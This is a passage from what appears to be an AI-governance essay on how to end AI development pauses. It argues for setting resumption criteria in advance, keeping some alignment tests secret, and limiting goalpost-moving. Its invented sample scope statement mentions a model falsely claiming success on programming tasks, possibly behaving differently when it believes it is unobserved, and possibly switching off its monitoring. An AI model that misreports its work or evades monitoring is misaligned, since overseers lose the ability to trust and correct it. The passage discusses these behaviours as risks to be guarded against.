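Other people may want a pause to continue whatever the results are. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes a conversation with antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, who expects businesses threatened by AI to support a pause for their own benefit. antra also thinks politics would make ending a pause nearly impossible, and that people would foresee this and act on it. Defying the pause would be very tempting, because AI is useful even in secret, whereas a weapon of mass destruction has few everyday uses. antra doubts limits on training could hold for more than three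 or four years. The person who recorded the conversation had supported a pause and became warier of one, but still favoured a slowdown planned carefully in advance.

These predictions about politics aren't based on measurements, and the general pause on recombinant DNA research did end in less than a year. They are still a good reason to agree on the terms for ending a pause before it starts. Otherwise, researchers could face one group that accepts any positive result and another that rejects them all.

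Funders can reduce the pressure on safety teams by paying them for a fixed period regardless of what they find, and by rewarding people who discover faults as well as people who fix them.

It also helps to have a separate team write some of the tests and keep them secret until the alignment method is finished. Anthropic's August risk report covers eight ways that a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe, and Mowshowitz similarly argues that ruling them out is much less reassuring if Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind. Separate tests are also useful because, in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, a better test score did not always carry over to other audits. But a secret test loses its value if researchers can keep trying until they pass, so evaluators need to limit the attempts or write new tests.

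### Is this moving the goalposts?

A company that meets one condition and is then given another may suspect that its critics will never be satisfied. The complaint is fair if the critics thought of the new condition only after seeing the result. Publishing the conditions in advance holds both sides to them. An organisation that would oppose resuming development whatever the evidence should say so openly instead of proposing tests that could never change its mind.

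New evidence can still justify a new requirement. When FAA pilots found a second fault in the Boeing 737 MAX, regulators were right to demand a second repair, because the plane had not yet met the original standard of being safe to fly. Dai's hidden problems are harder to plan for, since nobody can write a specific condition for a danger nobody has noticed. Those who set the criteria can at least decide beforehand who may add a condition, what evidence they must produce and how quickly others must respond.

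Similar rules should apply to companies that want to relax their own standards. Mowshowitz accepts that they sometimes should, because nobody would risk making a strict rule if it could never be loosened. But Mowshowitz wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a decision is pending, and thinks companies should sometimes accept the downsides of following a rule that has come to look foolish. Campaigners who want to add a condition just before a restart should have to clear the same bar.

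None of these safeguards can by itself stop a company whose leaders would resume training whatever the evidence showed. In that case, a careful list of limitations changes only the public record. That record may still help a regulator, a court or a shareholder, but someone with the power to stop the company has to act on it. If a company keeps ignoring a safety organisation's warnings, the organisation can end the partnership and explain why. The company would lose some credibility, but the organisation would lose its access, and an organisation that depends on that access may wait too long to leave.

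### A sample scope statement

Suppose a team has trained a model to admit when it fails at a programming task, while its company has paused the training of a more capable model. The paragraph below could go under the main result in the paper and the press release. Its figures are invented, but the limit of 1 in 3,300 follows from the earlier rule that *n* tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*.

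> After training, the model's false claims of success fell from 800 to 50 in 10,000 programming tasks. The team set a target of 100 before training began, and an outside group chose the tasks and ran the final test. This result supports using the method on the same model, for similar work and with monitoring. It does not show that the model is honest about other things, that it behaves the same way when it believes nobody is checking, or that the method works on more capable models. The model never tried to switch off its monitoring during the test, but it might still do so as often as once in 3,300 tasks. The team did not study theft of the model, misuse by its owners or the wider effects of releasing it, and there may be dangers that nobody has identified. The result is not a sufficient reason to start or resume training a more capable model. It would be a stronger reason if the method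 also met targets set in advance on several existing models of increasing capability. The team will publicly correct any claim that goes further than this.
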